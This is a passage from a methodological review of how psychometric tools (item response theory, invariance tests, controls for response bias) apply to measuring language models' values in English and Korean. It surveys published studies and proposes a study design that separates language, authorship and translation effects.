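All these formulas require each item to have a correct answer. *Raising the Bar* (2024) provides something close to a correct answer by measuring how far a model conforms to given values, using new questions that get harder as the model passes. But someone has to decide which answers conform. For an item such as Emily's Thanksgiving dilemma, θ has to represent a trait, such as how strongly a model favours tradition, instead of an ability. The item's difficulty becomes the level of that trait at which a model is likely to agree.

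The graded response model handles answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

Pr(answer is k or higher) = σ(a · (θ − b_k))

Each answer above the lowest has its own threshold, b_k. Suppose the item's discrimination is 1 and its thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A model with a trait level of 1 has a 62 percent chance of answering 4 or higher and a 27 percent chance of answering 5, and its average answer is 3.66. If the Korean phrase for "strongly agree" is more forceful than the English one, the top threshold might rise from 2 to 3. The chance of a 5 then falls to 12 percent and the average to 3.51, although the model's trait level hasn't changed.

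Wallin and Huang explain that a DIF test for graded items can allow for a shift at a single threshold like this one. But the same answer labels usually appear under every item, including the anchors, so part of the shift could still look like a difference in the trait.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the graded response model to language models that rate texts. It treats each wording of the rating prompt as an item and the quality of the text as the trait. Researchers could similarly treat two Korean translations of one statement as two items and compare their thresholds.

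Graded models assume that agreement rises steadily with the trait. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness. Both committed traditionalists and people who reject tradition altogether may disagree with a statement such as "Families should keep some old customs and drop others." Unfolding models allow agreement to peak in the middle and fall on both sides.

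### Choosing between two statements

Another option is to have the model compare two statements instead of rating each one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired 60 personality statements so that the two in each pair measured different traits but sounded about equally desirable. The model says on a seven-point scale which statement fits better:

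Pr(answer is k or higher) = σ((u_right − u_left) / √2 − κ_k)

Here u is how well a statement fits the respondent, which depends on the trait the statement measures, and κ_k is a threshold. A habit of agreeing with everything would raise both values of u by the same amount, so their difference would not change.

Okada and colleagues had nine models answer as 50 invented people, with instructions either to be honest or to make the best impression. The second instruction shifted scores a great deal with ordinary ratings but much less with paired statements, whose scores still largely matched the assigned personalities.

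The pairs in a translated value test would have to be matched again in each language. "I respect my elders" and "I think for myself" might sound equally admirable in English but not in Korean, and comparing them would then reintroduce the bias that the comparison was meant to remove.

### Questions that models decline to answer

Value tests also have to account for refusals. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) scored replies to 105 statements about US politics in two stages. A two-parameter model estimated how likely a reply was to avoid taking a position, and a graded model then estimated how far the remaining replies leaned left or right. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided a position in 92.55 percent of its replies and Llama 3.2 1B in 55.02 percent. A single-stage score would have hidden how few of ChatGPT's replies took a position.

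The other four models in that study were versions of these two that the researchers had trained towards liberal or conservative views. This training ensured that the trait varied, which is necessary for estimating discrimination. But the 630 "respondents" were 105 runs of each of six models, so the estimates mainly reflect differences between those six. The test was only in English.

Refusals matter more when their rate differs between languages. Shao, Tao and colleagues gave nine models seven moral and personality questionnaires in English and Chinese for *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (April 2026). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. After up to five attempts per item, 17.16 percent of the English items had no valid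 answer, compared with 9.48 percent of the Chinese ones. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.06 and 6.45 percent.

Shao and colleagues scored each trait by averaging only the items a model answered. Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores on a trait could therefore come from partly different items, even though both versions of the questionnaire contained the same items. They also compared the two languages item by item, but without first adjusting for the overall difference in the trait, so the comparison can show where a model's answers differ but not whether a difference comes from the item or the trait.

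## Applying invariance tests to the value scores of language models

Invariance tests check whether a trait affects answers in the same way in two groups, so they need a trait to compare. People who favour tradition tend to show it in their answers to several different questions, but it isn't obvious that language models do the same. Ye and colleagues call this the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether a construct such as values means the same for a model as for a person. They note that researchers discuss invariance mostly when using models to test people, and less often when testing the models themselves.

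### Do a model's answers hang together?

Most of the direct evidence comes from personality tests. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B complete a 60-item questionnaire as 100 invented people. In human data, the items form five groups matching the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the models' answers formed these groups. GPT-4's answers came closest, but the five-trait model fit them with a CFI of at most 0.58, below the acceptable level of 0.95.

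Human answers don't fit simple models perfectly either. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the CFI was 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the habit of agreeing brought the human fit close to the acceptable level, but the software then found no solution for any of the language models.

Sühr and colleagues didn't go on to run a multi-group test, because a model that fits badly within each group can only fit worse when its loadings and intercepts have to match across groups. A simpler check, Cronbach's alpha, would not have revealed the poor fit. Alpha rises as the items on a scale correlate more strongly, and it reached 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, well above the usual minimum of 0.7.

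The models are now old, but a much larger study found a similar problem in recent ones. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. Of these, 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok 4.2. The study separates a respondent's trait from a general habit of answering high or low:

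answer = m + k · (θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the response bias. k is +1 for a forward-keyed item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reverse-keyed one such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Both quantities can be recovered from these averages:

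trait = 3 + (4.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 4

bias = (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.5

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the forward-keyed items score low on the reverse-keyed ones, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people.

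They then examined 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers looked (a correlation of −0.95). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 where nearly all the items were keyed the same way, but where the keying was balanced, the items hardly correlated after the reverse-keyed ones were rescored.

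The share for bias may be large because the models differ little in the traits, so it doesn't necessarily mean that every model is strongly biased. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, though ten models is a small sample. Some models lean towards high answers and others towards low ones. This may explain a result that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports from an earlier study, which found no consistent pattern in how changes to prompts affected models.

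The warning clearly applies to Schwartz's portraits, which have no reverse-keyed items, even though none of the 29 instruments measures values. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating across all the portraits, which removes a uniform bias but makes each score depend on the others. A model that rates only power lower in Korean would then seem to value tradition more in that language.

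The bias distorts comparisons between languages only if it changes with the language. If a model answers half a point too high in both English and Korean, the gap between its scores is still correct. But the study of yes and no answers to moral stories found that the bias depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so assuming that it cancels out would be risky.

Reverse-keyed items help only if researchers score them consistently. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, corrects an earlier version that compared human answers already reversed for these items with unreversed model answers. The earlier version's index, the forward average minus the reverse average, also measures the trait rather than the bias when applied to raw answers. On that index, GPT-5.4-mini had a shift towards agreement of 1.29. With both groups scored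 alike and an index that adds the two averages, the shift is 0.21 human standard deviations. The two figures can't be compared directly because the indices are on different scales.

### Value structures that appear under some prompts

Studies of values are more encouraging, at least when the prompt describes a person. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together in people and opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) looks for this circle in answers from GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). Each model completed a 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each kind of prompt.

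With the questionnaire alone, the models' values were far from the human circle, with a misfit between 0.42 and 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match. The misfit fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the models were prompted to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The models then gave high scores to that value and its neighbours on the circle, and low scores to the values opposite.

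*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) reports the same pattern in seven open-weight models: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) and Qwen3-235B. Similarity to the human circle ranged from 71 to 88 out of 100. On average, it was highest when the simulated population included runs without a value prompt, to represent the 53 percent of people who have no single dominant value.

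These results show that models have learned which values go together in people. They are weaker evidence that a model has such values itself, because the variation came from the prompts. Rozen and colleagues similarly say that the runs without a described person give no reason to treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had models rank 140 English value statements, which avoided both descriptions of people and the tendency to agree. They tested 12 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2, and Qwen3 8B, 32B and Max. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The structure of each model's rankings correlated only weakly with that of 35 people's rankings, between 0.04 and 0.37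 on one measure and between −0.04 and 0.18 on another.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the human structure came from differences between people, while each model's came from differences between its own repeated runs. There is no strong reason to expect random variation in one model's output to have the same structure as disagreement between people. Qwen3 8B and 32B gave identical rankings every time, which left no variation to analyse.

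Models' values might also be structured differently from humans'. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors from models' answers. The risk-taking factor correlated at 0.60 with Schwartz's self-direction and −0.78 with security, roughly as expected from his circular model of human values. The rationality factor had no correlation as high as 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values. An invariance test based only on Schwartz's scheme could miss such a factor.

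### Choosing the respondents

The results conflict partly because researchers chose different kinds of respondents. Factor analysis needs many respondents whose answers differ, and researchers have obtained them in three ways.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What a common factor would show |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Their training differs | Which answers go together from one model to another |
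| Repeated runs of one model | The program samples words at random | Which of the model's answers vary together by chance |
| One model playing many people | The prompts describe different people | What the model has learned about people's values |

Researchers need to test many different models before they can claim that models in general are less traditional in Korean. Running GPT-5.4 repeatedly gives a better estimate of its average answer, but provides evidence about only that model. Didenko and colleagues cite advice that tests that account for grouped data need about 50 groups (here, models). With the 11 to 20 models typical of this research, a test designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time can give them 8 to 12 percent of the time. Even 56 models are few for a factor analysis of a long questionnaire, and models from the same family share much of their training, so they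 are not fully independent.

Asking a model to play described people can still help check whether scores on an item change with the trait in both languages. Suppose a model scores 2.4 points higher on an item in English when playing a committed traditionalist than when playing someone indifferent to tradition, but only 1.2 points higher in Korean. The Korean difference is half as large, which would correspond to a lower factor loading. But the descriptions also have to be translated, and a weaker description in Korean would have the same effect.

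The same models usually answer in every language, so the English and Korean scores aren't independent groups, as they would be in a survey of Britain and Korea. Suppose 50 models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each language and a correlation of 0.8 between the two languages, and the average gap is 0.15. Treating the scores as two independent groups gives a standard error of 0.12, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing each model's two scores gives a standard error of 0.054, making the gap almost three times its standard error.

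Researchers can allow for this by fitting a single factor model to the data from both languages, with one trait per language and errors that may correlate between the two versions of an item. Psychologists use this approach when they test the same people twice.

### Moral foundations in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) relied on human data for evidence of invariance. Aksoy gave the newer, 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Each model completed the official versions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish 100 times each.

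Language, model and their interaction all had significant effects on the scores for every foundation. Aksoy also compared English, French, Spanish and Russian as a Western group with the other four languages. GPT-4o-mini's average score was higher in the Western group for care (4.64 against 4.27 out of 5) but lower for equality (2.59 against 3.08). Aksoy concludes that the models may have cultural biases.

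That conclusion requires scalar invariance, because it compares averages. Aksoy cites the human study by Atari and colleagues as showing that the questionnaire is invariant, but doesn't test invariance on the models' answers. Even full invariance in people's answers wouldn't establish it for the models, since a model might handle the Arabic answer options differently from an Arabic speaker.

Part of the pattern looks like a uniform tendency to give higher ratings. Mistral NeMo and Llama both scored higher in the Western group on all six foundations. Mistral NeMo's average gap was 0.44 points, and subtracting that from each of its gaps would reverse those for equality, authority and purity. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on some foundations and lower on others, so a uniform tendency can't explain its results.

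The instructions may have encouraged such a habit. They banned words including "cannot" and "however" and told the models not to write negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. Aksoy machine-translated the instructions and had native speakers check the translations, but the instructions could still push the models more strongly towards agreement in one language than in another.

The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treated each of the 3,200 completed questionnaires as a separate observation, although they came from only four models. The analysis can show that these four models answer differently in these eight versions, but it gives little basis for claims about language models in general.

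### Ideology in English and Chinese

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, an undated preliminary draft, Han and Liu used item response theory instead of simple averages. They put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3, 300 times per question, in English and in Chinese with both simplified and traditional characters. They then fitted the graded response model, where θ is the ideology of one language model in one language and a higher θ is more conservative. The discrimination and thresholds vary between questions but not between languages. This assumes that each question works identically in English and Chinese, which is the equivalent of scalar invariance. If a Chinese translation makes a conservative answer easier to choose, the effect is counted as a difference in θ.

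Their main finding is that the answers group by language more than by model. For most questions, though, a model's answers had almost the same distribution in English and Chinese, and a minority of questions produced large differences. Translation could have caused this pattern by changing the meaning of some items, but it would also appear if the models' values really differed between languages on a few topics. Researchers could give the most divergent questions separate thresholds in each language and check how far θ moves, which would help show how much of the gap depends on those questions.

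The two Chinese versions, which correspond to the surveys in mainland China and Taiwan, gave similar results. If translators worded those surveys independently, a few poor translations are less likely to be the cause. The cause could still be a feature that both versions share, such as how forceful the usual Chinese phrase for "strongly agree" is.

Han and Liu also had the models read short texts arguing for conservative or liberal positions. The conservative texts moved θ most in English, and the liberal ones moved it most in simplified Chinese. The sizes of these effects are comparable only if the questions discriminate equally in both languages, because a scale with common parameters will understate changes in a language where they discriminate less.

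They placed about 6,800 human respondents on the same scale as the models and added a second dimension to account for differences between the two groups. The groups remained clearly apart on both dimensions. This could mean that models hold unusual views, or that the questions don't measure the same thing in models as in people. The human scores may not be comparable between countries either, given Alemán and Woods's findings on the survey's value indices.

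### Linking native tests through people

Both studies used the same items in every language. Natively written tests in two languages have no items in common, so they can only be linked through their respondents.

Using the models to link the two languages would assume that each model has the same trait in both, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Human respondents could provide the link instead. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is an English benchmark of 520 replies to everyday questions, such as requests for advice. An average of 46 people rated how close each reply was to their own thoughts, and they also completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The researchers used a reply to measure a value only if its ratings correlated significantly with people's scores on that value, at more than 0.3 in either direction. They then tested 44 models with these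 replies.

This improves on relying on an annotator's guess because it ties the items to people who hold the values. When Han and colleagues checked samples from two older datasets in the same way, only 5 percent of the items in one and 10 percent in the other matched their original labels. But with 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 is barely significant. About 4 percent of unrelated pairs of reply and value would pass, which is up to about 220 of the 5,200 pairs. The researchers kept 549, so a sizeable minority of those may have passed by chance.

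Researchers could build a Korean benchmark in the same way, using Korean replies and Korean raters. Suppose Koreans who score 4 on the tradition questionnaire average 3.5 on the Korean items, and Americans who score 4 average 3.9 on the English items. A model that averages 3.5 in Korean and 3.9 in English would then have the same level of tradition in both languages.

However, the link depends on a questionnaire score of 4 meaning the same in Korean and English, and the questionnaire's 21 portraits failed scalar invariance tests among European countries. The method also assumes that the items measure values in models as they do in people.

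### A design with items from both languages

The design below combines shared items with native authorship. It is a proposal, with invented numbers, and not a description of an existing study.

English-speaking writers produce 20 items about tradition, and Korean-speaking writers produce another 20. Half of each set is reverse-keyed. Two translators independently translate every item into the other language. Before seeing any answers, bilingual reviewers choose 10 anchor items, five from each set.

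At least 60 models, drawn from as many developers as possible, answer all the items in both languages, with several prompt wordings and both orders of the answer options. Varying the prompts is a better use of the budget than repeating one prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an estimate that increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

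Several hundred people answer in each language as well. They include bilingual people, whom the researchers assign to a language at random.

Suppose these are the models' average ratings on the forward-keyed items:

| Items | Answered in English | Answered in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Written by English speakers | 3.8 (original) | 3.2 (translation) |
| Written by Korean speakers | 3.9 (translation) | 3.7 (original) |

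A study with only the translated English test would compare 3.8 with 3.2 and report that models are 0.6 points less traditional in Korean. A study with only native tests would compare 3.8 with 3.7 and find almost no difference. The four averages together allow three separate estimates:

language = [(3.2 − 3.8) + (3.7 − 3.9)] / 2 = −0.4

authorship = [(3.9 − 3.8) + (3.7 − 3.2)] / 2 = +0.3

translation = [(3.2 − 3.8) − (3.7 − 3.9)] / 2 = −0.2

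Answering in Korean lowers the ratings by 0.4, using items originally written in Korean raises them by 0.3, and translating items in either direction lowers them by 0.2. Ratings on the English test translated into Korean are therefore 0.6 lower than on the original, which combines the effects of language and translation. Ratings on the native Korean test are only 0.1 lower than on the native English test, because the effect of authorship offsets most of the effect of language.

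The reverse-keyed items then help to show whether the 0.4 is a change in the trait or a habit of answering lower. Averaged over both sets, the forward-keyed ratings are 3.85 in English and 3.45 in Korean. Suppose the reverse-keyed average in English is 2.15. The formulas of Meyer and colleagues then give a trait of 3.85 and no bias in English. In Korean, the result depends on the reverse-keyed average:

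| Reverse-keyed average in Korean | Trait in Korean | Bias in Korean | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 3.85 | −0.4 | Models answer every item lower |
| 2.15 | 3.65 | −0.2 | Half habit, half change in the trait |
| 2.55 | 3.45 | 0 | Models endorse tradition less |

Because every item exists in both languages, researchers can also run a DIF test on each one, using the reviewers' anchors. Suppose the score on an item about ancestral rites falls by 1.5 points while most others fall by about 0.4. Researchers can quickly check this item using the second translation. If its score then falls by about as much as the others, that would suggest a fault in the first translation. If the score falls by a similarly large amount in both translations, the cause is more likely to be the subject matter or a word with no close equivalent.

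The human answers help show whether the remaining gap comes from the models or from the items. Suppose the models' trait level is 0.4 lower in Korean, and bilingual people also score 0.3 lower on the Korean version. Because the researchers assigned each bilingual person a language at random, the two groups should hold similar values. Most of the models' gap could then come from how the items read in Korean. But bilingual people may really express less traditional views in Korean, so their answers are a useful but imperfect comparison.

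The larger human samples could support a full invariance test of the questionnaire. Sixty models are too few for that, but they could show whether a model that scores high on the English-written items also scores high on the Korean-written ones. If scores on the two sets correlate weakly within one language, even after allowing for response bias, the sets probably measure different things and researchers shouldn't average their scores.

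### Assumptions behind the estimates

The three estimates assume that translation has the same effect in both directions. If translation into Korean lowers ratings by 0.4 and translation into English has no effect, the same four averages imply a language effect of only −0.2. The second translations can show how much ratings depend on the translator, but not an effect that all translations into Korean share.

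The "translation" estimate measures how much lower ratings are when an item isn't in its original language, so it may include more than the effect of translated wording. Models might favour ancestral rites more in Korean, and Thanksgiving more in English, even if every translation were perfect. Native writers could test whether wording is part of the cause by rewriting the translated items in their own words, which would shrink the gap if it is.

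Reverse-keyed items can't detect every response style either. Suppose a model avoids the ends of the scale in Korean, so that its averages move from 3.85 and 2.15 to 3.6 and 2.4. The formulas then give a trait of 3.6 and no bias, so the model looks less traditional although only its use of the scale has changed. A model that scores below the midpoint on tradition would look more traditional in Korean for the same reason. If models on both sides of the midpoint all move towards it, this response style is a more likely explanation than a change of values.

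A model's tendency to give respectable answers is even harder to separate from its values, because the respectable answer is "agree" on some items and "disagree" on others. Meyer and colleagues point out that this kind of bias appears in the scores as part of the trait. If praising one's elders is more expected in Korean than in English, a model may score higher on tradition in Korean, and balanced keying won't remove the difference. Having the model choose between two equally desirable statements, with the pairs matched separately in each language, could reduce it.
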